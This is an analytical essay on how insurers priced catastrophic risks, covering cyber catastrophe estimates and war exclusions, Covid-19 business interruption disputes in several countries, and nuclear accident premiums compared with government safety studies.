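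Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *Courting Disaster* (2021) that good results in ordinary years are little evidence of the risk of such a catastrophe. In an estimate cited by Trout, the cyber insurer Coalition put the once-in-250-years US insured loss at $30 billion, about three times all US cyber premiums in 2023. A 0.4% yearly chance of losing $30 billion costs $120 million a year on average, or about 1% of those premiums. If the true frequency were once in 25 years, the average cost would be $1.2 billion, or about 12%, but most years would still pass without such a loss.

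The record from 2017 to 2025 is too short to show whether a catastrophe comes once in 250 years or once in 25. Nine years without one would occur 96% of the time in the first case and 69% of the time in the second. Insurers could be charging a tenth of what they need to cover a catastrophe and still report the same loss ratios.

Published estimates of an extreme loss are hard to compare because some count what insurers would pay and others count damage to the whole economy. These are the main ones Trout lists:

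| Year of estimate | Scope | Insured loss | Economic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | World, probability not defined | £20 billion | |
| 2015 | US, chosen scenarios, over five years | | $1,024 billion |
| 2018 | World's financial sector, once in 100 years | | $270–350 billion |
| 2019 | US, chosen scenarios | $23.8 billion | |
| 2023 | US, chosen scenarios, over five years | | $1,100 billion |
| 2023 | US, once in 250 years | $30 billion | |

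Trout also lists an insured loss of £29 billion for Britain. The table omits this figure because it probably measures something other than insured losses. It comes from a report on the government's finances and is larger than both US figures, although the British economy is far smaller.

The estimates of economic losses cannot be converted into estimates of insured losses. Two of them add up five years of damage, including slower growth, which cyber policies do not cover. Trout thinks the estimates might agree to within a factor of ten once such differences are removed. An insurer that is wrong by that much about its largest possible loss may not survive, although such agreement would be respectable for a scientific question.

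The two US estimates of insured losses are closer to each other, and the market grew a great deal between them. The 2019 estimate equals more than seven years of US premiums at the time, and the 2023 estimate equals about three. If the two estimates cover similar policies, which is uncertain, the repricing left insurers better able to pay for a catastrophe.

Much of that loss would fall on reinsurers. Insurers passed 50 to 65% of the world's cyber premiums to them in 2022, and the NAIC reports that five companies hold about 62% of the cyber reinsurance market. The loss ratios above are calculated before reinsurance, so they cannot be used to judge how a catastrophe would affect those five.

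### What the policies leave out

The record is good partly because insurers declined to cover some losses. Trout acknowledges this, and attributes the market's profits both to accurate pricing and to exclusions and sublimits for catastrophes.

Policies usually impose a waiting period of some hours before the insurer starts to pay for lost income. According to Verisk's *PCS Global Cyber*, this is why insurers lost little from the WannaCry attack and from outages at Amazon Web Services and the internet company Dyn. Policies also limit the total payout, and Target, Home Depot and Anthem used up their cover well before anyone knew the final cost of their data breaches. Some policies exclude claims that result from a company's failure to maintain adequate security.

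Of the US cyber claims that insurers closed in 2024, 74% ended without a payment. Companies often report an incident before they know whether the cost will exceed the deductible, so insurers didn't necessarily reject all of these claims.

The exclusions that matter most for catastrophic losses concern governments. According to the NAIC, US cyber policies typically exclude war, terrorism and other hostile acts. The Merck ruling concerned property policies, but it cast doubt on whether older wording of this kind would exclude a cyber attack on ordinary businesses.

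Lloyd's had already required more specific wording. In August 2022 it told its underwriters that stand-alone cyber policies beginning or renewing from 31 March 2023 must exclude losses from war. The policies must also exclude losses from state-backed cyber attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or its security capabilities. Each policy must specify whether this exclusion applies to computers outside the affected country, and how the insurer and the customer will decide whether a state was behind an attack.

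This exclusion depends on how much damage an attack does to a country, whereas the New Jersey judges had asked whether the action was military. Ordinary spying by a state would normally remain covered. An attack that shut down a country's power grid or banking system would probably be excluded if the insurer could show that a state was behind it. If the same attack damaged a company abroad, as NotPetya damaged Merck, coverage would depend on what the company's policy says about computers outside that country.

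Proving who was responsible may be difficult. Governments can take months to accuse another state publicly, and they may disagree or keep their evidence secret. An insurer that relies on the exclusion could therefore still have to pay.

The exclusion for major state-backed attacks protects insurers from some of the largest correlated losses, but it also means that premiums can be low even when the chance of such an attack is high.

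## Pandemic losses under business interruption policies

In the spring of 2020, governments closed shops, hotels and restaurants to slow the spread of Covid-19. Owners in many countries claimed for lost income under the business interruption cover in their property policies, and most insurers replied that they had never agreed to cover a pandemic. Insurers had faced the same dispute on a small scale after the 2003 SARS outbreak in Asia.

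### SARS and the virus exclusion of 2006

SARS, a coronavirus disease like Covid-19, killed about 800 people in 2002 and 2003. Travellers stayed away from Hong Kong, and its hotels claimed on their policies. In October 2003 the hotel group Mandarin Oriental (2003) announced a $16 million settlement with its insurers. According to InsureReinsure, ten hotels and developers in Hong Kong's New World group claimed HK$300 million (about US$40 million) from six insurers, which had paid half of it before the dispute reached court.

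New World's policies explicitly covered a "notifiable human infectious or contagious disease" within 25 miles, as quoted in Mondaq's *Clear Cut Tests Preferred in the Interpretation of Policy Terms*. A disease is notifiable if doctors must report cases to the authorities. The policies did not list which diseases qualified, and Hong Kong made SARS notifiable only in late March 2003. Clyde & Co's *Hong Kong Insurance Update* (2012) explains that the hotels also claimed for losses from 9 March, before the change. The courts rejected this part of the claim, so the insurers did not have to cover those few weeks of losses.

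Insurers in Hong Kong then tightened their policy conditions, limited payouts or excluded epidemics altogether, an industry veteran told the South China Morning Post (*Insurers may not cover business losses related to Hong Kong’s shutdown orders*). By 2012 most disease clauses there defined "notifiable" or listed the diseases, according to Clyde & Co.

In July 2006 ISO, the body that drafts the US insurance industry's standard policies, produced an exclusion for loss from any virus, bacterium or other microorganism that can cause disease. It applied to every part of the policy, including cover for lost income and for closures ordered by a public authority. Podoshen (2006) explained the reasons to insurers in *New Endorsements Filed to Address Exclusion of Loss Due to Virus*. The standard policy already excluded contamination as a form of pollution, but some courts read pollution exclusions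 narrowly, and whether a virus on a surface damages property was open to argument. Property policies had "not been a source of recovery" for such losses, Podoshen wrote, but a pandemic might lead policyholders to try to claim for them. Four months later a second drafting body, the American Association of Insurance Services, filed a similar exclusion because of avian flu, Insurance Journal reported.

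Policyholders' lawyers later used this history against the insurers. *History of Physical Loss* (2022) argues that the SARS payments and the virus exclusion both confirm that insurers understood "physical loss" to include more than damage. The SARS payments are weak evidence for this, at least in New World's case, because its policies explicitly covered infectious disease. The exclusion is better evidence, but drafters also write exclusions to prevent arguments they expect to win. The exclusion does show that American insurers had seen the problem fourteen years before Covid-19 and had a remedy, which ISO left each insurer free to use or not.

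### The scenarios insurers used

Large insurers also tested their finances against hypothetical pandemics. According to Richter and Wilson's *Covid-19* (2020), insurers usually took SARS as the mild case and the 1918 influenza, which killed at least 50 million people, as the extreme one. Most rejected the plagues of the sixth and fourteenth centuries as too extreme to be useful.

The scenarios led insurers to expect that their investments would suffer far more than their claims would. Property and liability claims would be small because policies limited or excluded pandemics. Richter and Wilson compared this expectation with events up to the middle of 2020:

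| Area | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Investments | The largest source of losses | Large losses, much as expected |
| Wider economy | A serious recession | Worse than expected |
| Life and health claims | Small compared with investment losses | As expected |
| Property and liability claims | Small | Far larger than expected, mainly from business interruption and cancelled events |
| Insurers' own operations | Staff could work remotely | As expected |

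The comparison is somewhat generous to the insurers. Richter and Wilson assembled the "expected" scenario themselves in 2020, from what firms may typically have assumed, and Wilson worked for a company in the Allianz insurance group. Even so, the scenario was wrong about property claims. It was built on the assumption that exclusions would hold, so it could not be used to test what would happen if they failed. Insurers had also assumed that a few large events might be cancelled in a year, but not that nearly all of them would be.

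Richter and Wilson suggest that insurers saw pandemics as a life insurance matter and that property underwriters did not look at them. Property insurers had received at least one warning. In *Pandemic Potential Insurance Impacts*, published in 2008, Lloyd's noted that pandemics had come every 30 to 50 years since the 1600s. Some hotel policies covered lost income if guests fell ill, and Lloyd's warned that in a pandemic all the hotels with this cover might claim at once, possibly more than once in a year if the disease came in waves. Lloyd's found it hard to see how a pandemic could trigger ordinary business interruption cover, but expected the worst-hit industries to search for "deep pockets".

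### The wordings that decided who was paid

Whether a closed business could collect depended mostly on which of three kinds of clause its policy contained.

Basic business interruption cover requires physical loss or damage. If a fire destroys a restaurant's kitchen, the property section pays for a new one and the business interruption section pays for the income lost until it is ready. If the restaurant closes because of a virus, the kitchen is still intact, so there is no damage of this kind to trigger the cover.

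Disease clauses cover income lost because a notifiable disease occurs at the premises or within a stated radius, often 25 miles. Unlike the basic cover, they do not require property damage. Insurers sold them as extensions, usually with a sublimit.

Public authority clauses cover closure by a government or the police. Some require damage to a neighbouring property, as when a gas explosion leads the police to seal off a street. Others require only that an authority has prevented the owner from using the premises.

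Richter and Wilson report the argument that insurers wrote the disease clauses with a single business in mind, such as a restaurant that closes because an employee has an infectious disease. An underwriter could estimate how often that happens and treat each case as independent. But unless the wording limited cover to such cases, the clause could also apply to a national lockdown.

### Britain and FCA v. Arch

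Many British policies for small businesses included disease or public authority clauses. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how insurers treat customers, brought a test case on sample wordings from eight insurers and estimated that the case could affect about 370,000 policyholders. In January 2021 the UK Supreme Court decided *FCA v. Arch*, mostly in the policyholders' favour.

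A typical disease clause covered interruption following the occurrence of a notifiable disease within 25 miles of the premises. The court first read this narrowly, treating each person's illness as a separate occurrence, so the policy covered only the effects of cases within 25 miles.

The insurers argued that local Covid-19 cases had not caused a pub's losses, because the lockdown was national and the government would have closed the pub even if nobody within 25 miles had caught the disease. They were applying what lawyers call the "but for" test, under which an event causes a loss only if the loss would not have happened without it.

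The Supreme Court held that the "but for" test gives the wrong answer when many similar events combine. It imagined twenty people pushing a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. The bus would still have fallen if any one of them had not pushed, so under the test none of them caused the fall. In the same way, the government had acted because of all the cases in the country together, and the court treated each case as an equally effective cause of the restrictions. A policyholder therefore had to show only that at least one person within the radius had the disease when the government imposed the measure.

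This conclusion rested partly on what the parties had agreed. Anyone who insures against notifiable diseases knows that they spread and that the authorities respond to an outbreak as a whole. The policies did not say that cover would end if the disease also occurred outside the circle. Few buyers would have expected the insurers' reading, under which a business could have collected after a small local outbreak but not after a large one.

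The insurers also relied on "trends clauses", which adjust a payment to reflect what the business would have earned without the insured event. They argued that customers would have stayed at home during a pandemic even without the insured closure. An English court had accepted a similar argument in 2010 about a New Orleans hotel damaged by hurricanes, reasoning that the hotel would have had few guests in a devastated city even if it had escaped damage. The Supreme Court overruled that decision and held that an insurer may not reduce a payment because of other effects of the same underlying cause, here the pandemic.

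The court held that an official instruction could satisfy a public authority clause before it became law, if it was clearly mandatory. A business could also claim for losing the use of part of its premises, or for being unable to carry on a distinct part of its trade. Small differences in wording still mattered. Mishcon de Reya's *Latest development in COVID-19 business interruption claims* describes an arbitration over a policy from the insurer China Taiping, decided by Lord Mance, a former Supreme Court judge. The policy covered closures by the police or another "competent local authority", and he ruled that this phrase did not include the national government.

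After the ruling on causation, the radius in these clauses gave insurers almost no protection against a large outbreak, though underwriters may have thought it would. It still limited their exposure to small ones. A circle with a radius of 25 miles covers nearly 2,000 square miles, and during a national epidemic almost any such circle in Britain would contain a case. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal applied the same reasoning to clauses that cover disease at the premises. That made further claims possible, although these policyholders still have to prove that someone with the disease had been on the premises.

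### The United States

Most American claims depended on the meaning of the phrase "direct physical loss or damage". The NAIC found in 2020 that 98% of business interruption policies required physical loss, and 83% excluded viruses or pandemics. It also counted 201,285 claims for losses related to Covid-19. Insurers had closed 164,178 of them, or 82%, without payment.

Policyholders argued that "loss" must mean something other than "damage", or the policy would not need both words. *History of Physical Loss* points to theft, which standard policies cover even if the thief leaves the goods unaltered. On this view, if the government shuts an owner out of a dining room, the owner has physically lost it. Insurers replied that the owner still had the dining room. They also pointed out that the policies pay for lost income until the owner has repaired or replaced the property, and a closed restaurant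 had nothing to repair. The insurers seem to have the better reading of the policy as a whole, although the comparison with theft shows that "physical loss" is less clear than they claimed.

The COVID Coverage Litigation Tracker, an academic database, had recorded more than 2,000 suits by April 2022. Federal courts had dismissed a large majority of the cases they decided. State courts ruled for policyholders somewhat more often, but more than 70% of their decisions still went to insurers.

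Virus exclusions helped insurers, but many insurers won without one. In 2024 California's Supreme Court ruled on a policy that the insurer, Vigilant, had chosen to issue without the exclusion. The court held that the presence of the COVID-19 virus generally does not amount to physical loss or damage. The highest courts of more than a dozen other states also ruled for insurers, either before that decision or soon after it.

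North Carolina's Supreme Court disagreed in December 2024, and two rulings it issued on the same day show how an exclusion could decide a case there. In one, a group of restaurants had policies with no virus exclusion. The court held that a reasonable buyer could read "direct physical loss" to include losing the use of a dining room under a government order, and it resolved the ambiguity against the insurer. In the other, the insurer won because its policy excluded contamination, which it defined to include viruses.

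Some large claims remained open. Mandarin Oriental, which had collected for SARS losses, again had policies with a contagious disease endorsement in 2020. *US Court Declines to Dismiss Mandarin Hotel COVID-19 Claim Against Insurers* (Insurance Journal, 2024) reports that a federal judge in New York found the wording could support the group's claim against the insurers HDI Global and Generali. *Mandarin Can Get Reserves, Reinsurance Info In COVID Row* (Setty, 2025) puts the claimed losses at over $223 million, about fourteen times the SARS settlement.

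Richter and Wilson note that eight American states also considered bills requiring insurers to pay for pandemic closures despite exclusions, but none became law. If one had, insurers would have owed claims on a risk they had excluded and not charged for.

### Germany, France and Australia

Courts elsewhere also decided cases on details the drafters had probably thought unimportant. Many German policies for hotels and restaurants covered closures caused by diseases named in the country's Infection Protection Act. Richter and Wilson describe the dispute over whether this meant the Act as it stood when the insurer sold the policy or as later amended. In 2022 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for an insurer whose policy contained its own complete list of diseases, which did not include Covid-19. In 2023 it found the wording of another policy unclear because it referred to the Act without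 giving a date. The court read the wording in the policyholder's favour and held that the policy covered the second lockdown, because parliament had added Covid-19 to the Act by then.

France's financial regulator reviewed policies in 2020 and found that 93.3% did not cover the pandemic, 2.6% did and 4.1% were unclear. The best-known dispute concerned restaurant policies from AXA. They covered closure because of an epidemic, but not if the authorities had closed any other establishment in the same *département* (an administrative district) for the same reason. The exclusion let AXA cover independent closures while avoiding correlated ones. Restaurant owners objected that an outbreak that closed only one business would hardly count as an epidemic. In 2021 AXA offered €300 million to settle with about 15,000 of them, and the following year France's highest civil court upheld the exclusion.

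In Australia, many policies excluded diseases listed under the Quarantine Act 1908. Parliament had replaced that Act in 2016, but insurers had not updated their policies. In November 2020, an appeal court in New South Wales held that the old exclusion did not apply to Covid-19. Insurers still won most of a second group of test cases in 2022, because policyholders also had to show that the policy wording covered their losses.

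### Insured losses and lost output

Early estimates of the pandemic's cost to insurers varied widely. Richter and Wilson quote one broker's estimates for American and British property and liability claims, which ranged from $11 billion in an optimistic case to $140 billion in the worst case. The broker's moderate estimate was $38 billion, about half of it from business interruption.

The Geneva Association, a group of insurance company chief executives, published a narrower estimate. *An Investigation into the Insurability of Pandemic Risk* (Schanz, Eling and colleagues, 2020) put worldwide insured losses from business interruption, including some cancelled events, at $20 billion to $40 billion. The United States accounted for $10 billion to $20 billion of this, including an allowance for claims that courts or legislators might force insurers to pay. American courts mostly ruled for insurers,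 so the US figure was probably too high. The British ruling came three months after the estimate and will have increased losses in Britain.

The same report projected that the world would lose $4.5 trillion of output in 2020, while insurers collected about $30 billion a year in premiums for business interruption. (The association's press release, which Contant (2020) quotes in *How much premium it would take for P&C insurers*, uses "more than US$4 trillion".) Insurers would need 150 years of business interruption premiums to pay for one year of the pandemic. Even the premiums for all property and liability insurance, about $1.6 trillion a year, would take almost three years to cover that loss.

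The comparison overstates how far the losses exceeded what insurers could pay. Schanz and colleagues concede that lost output is an imperfect measure of what businesses would claim. Many businesses buy no interruption cover, and policies have limits and deductibles. The $4.5 trillion figure also relied on a World Bank forecast that the world economy would shrink by 5.2%. It shrank by about 3%, which on the same basis would be a loss of about $2.6 trillion, or 87 years of premiums. But after any plausible correction, the figure would still be far more than insurers could have paid from business interruption premiums.

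### Why insurers could not pool the risk

Spread across the world's businesses, the average cost of pandemic closures would be high but not absurd, and it is not the main obstacle to insuring them. Schanz and colleagues cite industry experts who expect a major pandemic every 30 to 40 years. If each one cost $4.5 trillion, the average would be $113 billion to $150 billion a year. That is four or five times current business interruption premiums, but less than a tenth of all property and liability premiums.

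Pandemic losses are hard to insure because they arrive all at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a one-in-35 chance of closing in any year. If the closures are independent, the insurer expects about 286 closures a year and can pay nearly all claims from each year's premiums. If a pandemic closes all 10,000 together, the yearly average is the same, but the insurer has about 34 years with no claims for every year with 10,000.

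Insurers have two other ways to spread a concentrated loss, and a pandemic weakens both. They can spread it geographically, as they do with hurricanes and earthquakes, but a pandemic reaches every continent within months. They can also spread it over time by saving premiums in quiet years, but that works only if the pandemic comes late. An insurer saving for a one-in-35-year event that happened in year five would have a seventh of the money it needed, before investment income. Shareholders or reinsurers would have to supply the rest, but Schanz and colleagues put the capital of all the world's property and liability insurers at $1.6 trillion, about a third of the loss they expected. Pandemics also reduce the value of insurers' investments just as claims arrive.

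Another difficulty is that governments decide how much a pandemic costs businesses. Schanz and colleagues argue that officials would close businesses more readily, and for longer, if insurers were paying. Richter and Wilson see a similar problem with policyholders, and note that in 2020 the organisers of Wimbledon, who had cancellation cover, cancelled the tournament, while those of the French Open, who did not, postponed theirs. Two tournaments are weak evidence, and it seems unlikely that many governments would have prolonged a lockdown so that restaurants could collect insurance money.

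### What insurers had charged for the risk

In most American policies, an exclusion or a requirement of physical damage held. Insurers had charged nothing for pandemic risk under these policies and owed nothing, so they had not mispriced it.

Where policy wording failed to exclude pandemic closures, insurers had provided silent cover, as they had for NotPetya. Insurers say they never intended to cover these closures, so they cannot have charged for them. The missing charge would have been fairly small across the industry. If a pandemic occurs every 30 to 40 years, insured losses of $20 billion to $40 billion average $0.5 billion to $1.3 billion a year, or roughly 2 to 4% of business interruption premiums. The missing charge was far larger for the policies that had to pay. For example, if a pandemic every 35 years would exhaust a disease clause's £50,000 sublimit, the insurer needs to charge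 about £1,400 a year for pandemics alone.

British disease clauses explicitly covered notifiable disease, and insurers may have charged something for local outbreaks. Any such charge would have reflected the chance of one restaurant closing, not the chance of all of them closing together. The insurers therefore underestimated the probability of a claim and the correlation between claims, and they misjudged how courts would read their wording.

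A proper price would also have covered the cost of holding capital. To be sure of paying $40 billion at any moment, insurers must keep roughly that much capital available. If investors wanted 6% a year for putting it at risk, the capital would cost $2.4 billion a year, about twice the expected claims. A premium that covered both claims and capital would look expensive to a buyer who thought only about how often pandemics occur.

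### Life insurers

Life insurers knowingly covered pandemic deaths. Their policies generally had no pandemic exclusion, and the insurers had good records of how epidemics raise death rates. Schanz and colleagues describe a standard scenario of 1.5 extra deaths per 1,000 people. In the United States, that would mean about 500,000 deaths and would cost life insurers about $15 billion, or 3% of their capital. A repeat of 1918, with 1.9 million American deaths, would cost them about a quarter of their capital, but few would fail.

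Schanz and colleagues wrote in October 2020 that 500,000 deaths was more than official estimates of the eventual American toll. By the middle of 2022 the country had recorded more than a million deaths from Covid-19, about twice as many as in the standard scenario, though over more than two years. *The possibilities and limits of insurance as governance in insuring pandemics* concludes that the extra deaths posed no fundamental problem for life insurers, although they had not anticipated so many.

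Part of this was luck, because Covid-19 mostly killed older people. They tend to have little life insurance and are more likely to receive annuities, which pay an income until death. When deaths among older people rise, an insurer that sells both products pays more death claims but less in annuities. Lloyd's had warned in 2008 against relying on this offset, because the 1918 influenza killed many people of working age.

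Life insurers also had an easier risk to price. Even a severe pandemic kills only a small percentage of policyholders, while a lockdown can close most businesses in a country. A life policy pays when someone dies, so the insurer did not have to predict what a government would order or how a court would read "physical loss".

### The pandemic policy of 2018

Businesses could have bought insurance specifically for epidemics. In May 2018 the broker Marsh, the reinsurer Munich Re and the epidemic-modelling company Metabiota launched a policy called PathogenRX. Doyle (2020), Marsh's chief executive, told Congress that it was for industries such as aviation, hospitality, gaming, construction and retail. According to Artemis, its payment triggers included a Metabiota index of public alarm about a disease. This kind of cover, called parametric insurance, avoids disputes about physical damage because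 payment depends on a measurement that both sides agreed on beforehand.

No company had bought the policy before Covid-19, according to Insurance Journal's *This Insurance Would Have Helped in Coronavirus Crisis But Nobody Bought It* (2020). A Marsh executive told CNN Business that sales had been slow, partly because potential buyers thought the policy was expensive for the risk.

The terms that Munich Re quoted are not public, so we cannot tell whether the price was too high or buyers were too complacent, though both are plausible. The price had to cover the cost of capital as well as expected claims, and probably included an ambiguity loading. Schanz and colleagues suggest that buyers underestimated the chance of a pandemic and expected governments to rescue them, as many governments then did. Some buyers may also have thought they were already covered. In April 2020 Marsh's Lacovara told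 Insurance Journal that risk managers had become "painfully aware" that their property policies excluded pandemics, which suggests that some had not known. A policy that charges for a risk is harder to sell to buyers who already have silent cover for it, or mistakenly believe they do.

Before January 2020, buyers would not pay Munich Re's price for epidemic cover, but demand appeared as soon as the danger was visible. A WIRED article quoted on the blog Isegoria describes buyers "banging at the door" early that month, when the virus was still confined to China. Gunther Kraut, Munich Re's head of epidemic insurance, considered selling cover for businesses outside Asia but decided that the risk was too great.

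In 2021 Marsh still had a fact sheet for the policy, offering help from Munich Re's specialists in designing cover (Marsh 2021), so the episode did not end the product at once. Munich Re's willingness to sell a limited amount at a price it chose also weakens the claim by Schanz and colleagues that pandemic closures are uninsurable because nobody can model them. But a quoted price with no buyers is poor evidence of a risk's probability, because it includes the seller's charges for capital and uncertainty, and no customer has agreed that the cover is worth that much.

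## Nuclear accidents and terrorism as comparison cases

When American power companies began planning nuclear reactors in the 1950s, insurers had no record of accidents at commercial plants on which to base their prices. Trout explains that the companies were largely unwilling to build without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required the companies to carry liability cover and promised government support for losses beyond it. Insurers combined their capacity in a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), to sell that cover.

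Trout regards nuclear insurance as a case of successful long-term pricing, but the original documents support only part of this account. The main evidence is a 1981 study of premiums, which implied a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study had estimated once in 20,000. According to Trout, later accident data showed that the insurers' figure was more accurate. If so, insurance premiums reflected the risk of a new technology more accurately than a large government study did.

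### How the 1-in-400 figure was calculated

*Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981) examined, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whether power companies could set up a pool to pay for dismantling reactors. It was not meant to test insurers' judgment. Estimating the pool's cost required the yearly probability of an accident that closes a reactor for good and leaves more contamination than an ordinary closure would.

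They inverted the premiums of four existing insurance programmes, using a more detailed version of the premium-to-probability formula:

yearly probability = premium × share of claims money that goes to the largest losses × (1 − expense share) ÷ (payment for a large loss × adjustments)

ANI's property programme, for example, charged between $1 million and $1.75 million a year to cover up to $300 million of damage to a reactor. The researchers assumed that expenses took 30% of the premium and that maximum losses accounted for 75% of claims. At the lower premium, that leaves $525,000 a year for maximum losses. Dividing this by $300 million gives an annual probability of a maximum loss of 1 in 571. At the higher premium, the probability is 1 in 327.

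The last two programmes in the table belonged to the power companies themselves.

| Programme | What it covered | Yearly premium per reactor | Payment for a large loss | Implied probability before adjustments | After adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANI liability | Harm to outsiders | $0.27–0.75 million | $73–93 million | 1 in 492 to 1 in 277 | 1 in 571 to 1 in 219 |
| ANI property | Damage to the plant | $1.0–1.75 million | $300 million | 1 in 571 to 1 in 327 | 1 in 622 to 1 in 307 |
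| Nuclear Mutual Limited | Damage to the plant | $1.38 million | $375 million | 1 in 426 | 1 in 2,173 to 1 in 277 |
| Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited | Replacement electricity during a long shutdown | $1.51 million | $156 million | 1 in 187 | 1 in 757 to 1 in 64 |

The researchers discarded one liability result, 1 in 140, because it combined the highest premium with the smallest assumed loss. The highest premiums probably belonged to reactors near cities, where an accident would cost more.

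The adjustments account for money not reflected in the premium. An insurer that earns interest before it pays claims can charge less, so the same premium implies a higher probability of an accident. Refunds have the opposite effect. Nuclear Mutual returned unused money to its members every year, but after an accident it could bill them for up to fourteen times their yearly premium. Its premium implied an accident once in 2,173 reactor-years if it never meant to bill them, and once in 277 if it meant to bill them the full amount.

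Chernick and colleagues relied mainly on the two ANI programmes, which had narrower ranges. They concluded that the insurers were assuming a probability of about 1 in 400, with a range from 1 in 750 to 1 in 200.

### Premiums set after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a loss of cooling wrecked the reactor at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. Chernick and colleagues used premiums for 1981, which insurers had set in 1980. Because insurers were already paying for the accident by then, it cannot confirm the 1-in-400 figure as a forecast.

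By February 1981, American reactors of more than 300 megawatts had operated for 416 reactor-years, with one accident of the relevant kind. Including smaller reactors of the same general type raises the total to 517 reactor-years, still with one accident. Dividing one by 416 gives almost the same figure the researchers reached.

The calculation also uses the Three Mile Island accident as an input. The 75% share for maximum losses is the accident's $300 million property loss divided by all the property programme's losses to the end of 1980, adjusted for inflation. For liability, the accident had cost about $78 million in payments and reserves, while all other reactor incidents had cost less than $350,000 in total. Before the accident in March 1979, the researchers would have had to guess both shares.

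One inference dates from before the accident. In 1973, Denenberg used ANI's price for the last million dollars of liability cover to estimate the chance of a large nuclear accident at 1 in 1,700. Chernick and colleagues, who report the estimate in a footnote, did not trust the method because the law required reactor owners to buy the full amount of cover, so the way an insurer divided the price between the first million and the last might mean nothing.

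If Denenberg's method was sound, insurers in 1973 put the chance of a huge liability loss at about twelve times the chance that the Reactor Safety Study later gave for a core melt (an accident in which the reactor's fuel melts). That would be impressive, since the liability loss should be the rarer event. But the insurers' estimate is inferred from one price by a doubtful method, and Three Mile Island can't settle the matter because its liability claims may not have been large enough to count as a huge loss.

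The property programme collected $242 million in premiums from 1957 to 1979 and spent $40 million of that on expenses. Three Mile Island then cost $300 million, more than all the premiums collected. This comparison ignores interest and inflation, so it makes the loss look larger relative to premiums than it was, and a single large loss is weak evidence of underpricing. But the figures do not suggest that insurers had been overcautious before the accident, or that they had priced the risk well.

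### The comparison with the Reactor Safety Study

The Reactor Safety Study instead identified sequences of failures that could release radioactivity and estimated the probability of each. It put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with 90% confidence that the true figure was between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 100,000.

Chernick and colleagues warned that the results of the two methods were "not strictly comparable". An accident can ruin a reactor without melting its fuel. The Reactor Safety Study did not try to estimate how often accidents would cause major damage to the plant, but assumed that such accidents were much more likely than the ones it did study. For one of the two main reactor types, it put the probability of its mildest category of accident, with no melting and no breach of the containment building, at 1 in 2,500. Trout calls the insurers' figure a "core damage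 frequency", but Chernick and colleagues defined their event by whether the owner would have to close and decontaminate the reactor.

The difference in definition explains some of the fifty-fold gap, but probably not all of it. Chernick and colleagues calculated that if core melts were as rare as the Reactor Safety Study estimated, and each one cost ANI's liability programme its full $160 million limit, the premium should have been about $12,700 a year per reactor. The actual average was $380,000, thirty times as much. The real discrepancy was larger, because the engineers expected most core melts to cause less than $1 million of damage to other people's property.

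Insurers may have expected expensive claims from accidents that the engineers had not considered. ANI's $25 million settlement after Three Mile Island may have been one such cost. Insurers may also have thought the government's estimate was too low, or charged for something besides expected claims. Chernick and colleagues raised similar possibilities, including a flaw in their own formula, but did not choose between them.

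### The later accident record

Three Mile Island is fairly strong evidence against the government's estimate. Inspectors later found that about half the reactor's core had melted. If the risk of a core melt were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, as the government estimated, the chance of at least one in 517 reactor-years would be only 2.6%. At 1 in 4,000, the pessimistic end of the government's range, the chance would be about 12%, which is low but not absurd.

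A study at Oak Ridge National Laboratory then used near misses to estimate the risk of a severe accident. *Board Notification* (Purple, 1982) summarized the study for the boards that license reactors. The researchers screened about 19,400 reports of operating problems from 1969 to 1979 and selected 169 events that could have led to severe core damage if other equipment had also failed. They estimated the chance of severe core damage for each event and arrived at 1.7 to 4.5 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, or one every 220 to 590 reactor-years.

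This range includes the insurers' figure of 1 in 400 and is the best support for it, since the researchers did not use insurance prices. However, the range also depends partly on Three Mile Island. The other two major events were a fire at the Browns Ferry plant and a loss of instruments at Rancho Seco. Purple stressed that the estimate was not the NRC's position, and that changes the NRC had since required should remove about 85% of the risk. That would leave a risk of between 1 in 3,900 and 1 in 1,500.

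According to the NRC (1983), the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, concluded that the Oak Ridge study had overestimated the frequency by a factor of thirty. But the institute had added operating time up to 1982 without adding any near misses from 1979 to 1982, which was bound to lower its estimate. It had also counted the expected benefit of repairs made after past accidents, which is relevant to a forecast for the 1980s but not to the risk that insurers covered in the 1970s.

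The "later data" that Trout cites come from an NRC review, *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor 1992), which applied the near-miss method to events up to 1990. For each year, NRC staff added up the chances that the year's near misses would have ended in core damage. The Browns Ferry fire accounted for 93% of the total for 1975, and Three Mile Island for almost all of the total for 1979. No event in the 1980s was as serious. Taylor attributed much of the improvement to changes made after Three Mile Island, such as better operator training and more reliable backup cooling pumps.

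Taylor compared the 1970s with the 1980s and did not mention insurers or their premiums. The review also warned that the absolute level of its estimates had "large uncertainties" and that only the trend was reliable. It cannot show that 1 in 400 was more accurate than 1 in 20,000, and its trend suggests that 1 in 400 soon became too high.

The accident record since then also fits the lower rate better. No American power reactor has had a comparable accident since 1979. At least 70 reactors have operated throughout that time, which makes at least 3,150 reactor-years from 1981 to 2025. At a rate of 1 in 400 per reactor-year, we would expect about eight serious accidents, and the chance of none would be less than 1 in 2,000. At 1 in 20,000, the chance of none would be about 85%.

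The insurers did not necessarily misjudge the risk in 1981, because a yearly premium covers only one year's risk and reactors later became safer. But anyone who treated the 1981 premium as a lasting estimate would have been badly wrong. Serious accidents continued in other countries, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, but Chernick and colleagues had left foreign reactors out of their count because designs and regulation differed.

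Engineering estimates are also hard to check because there have been too few accidents to test them against, so GAO advised the NRC not to use them as the sole or primary basis for its decisions.

### Knowledge or an ambiguity loading

Even if 1 in 400 was about right for 1981, insurers may have thought an accident less likely and added an ambiguity loading to the premium. The calculation cannot show whether they did, because Chernick and colleagues assumed that premiums contained no extra charge for risk beyond the amounts already counted as expenses.

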